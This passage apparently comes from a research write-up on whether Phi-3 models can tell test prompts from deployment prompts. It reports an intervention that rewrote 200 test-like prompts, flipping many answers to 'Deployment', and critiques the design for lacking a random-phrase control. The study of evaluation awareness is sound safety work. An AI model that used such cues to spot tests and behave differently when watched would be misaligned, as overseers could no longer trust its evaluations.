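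In an intervention test, a language model used phrases drawn from the IG results to rewrite 200 prompts that the Phi-3 models and four others had confidently identified as tests. The rewrites changed Phi-3 Mini's answer to "Deployment" in 59.5% of cases and Phi-3 Medium's in 48.0%. With 200 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points from sampling alone.

The rewriting does not validate the IG scores, because the rewriting model also had instructions to replace artificial names and remove all testing language. Those instructions alone could have changed many answers. Repeating the test with the same instructions but randomly chosen phrases would show how much the IG results add.
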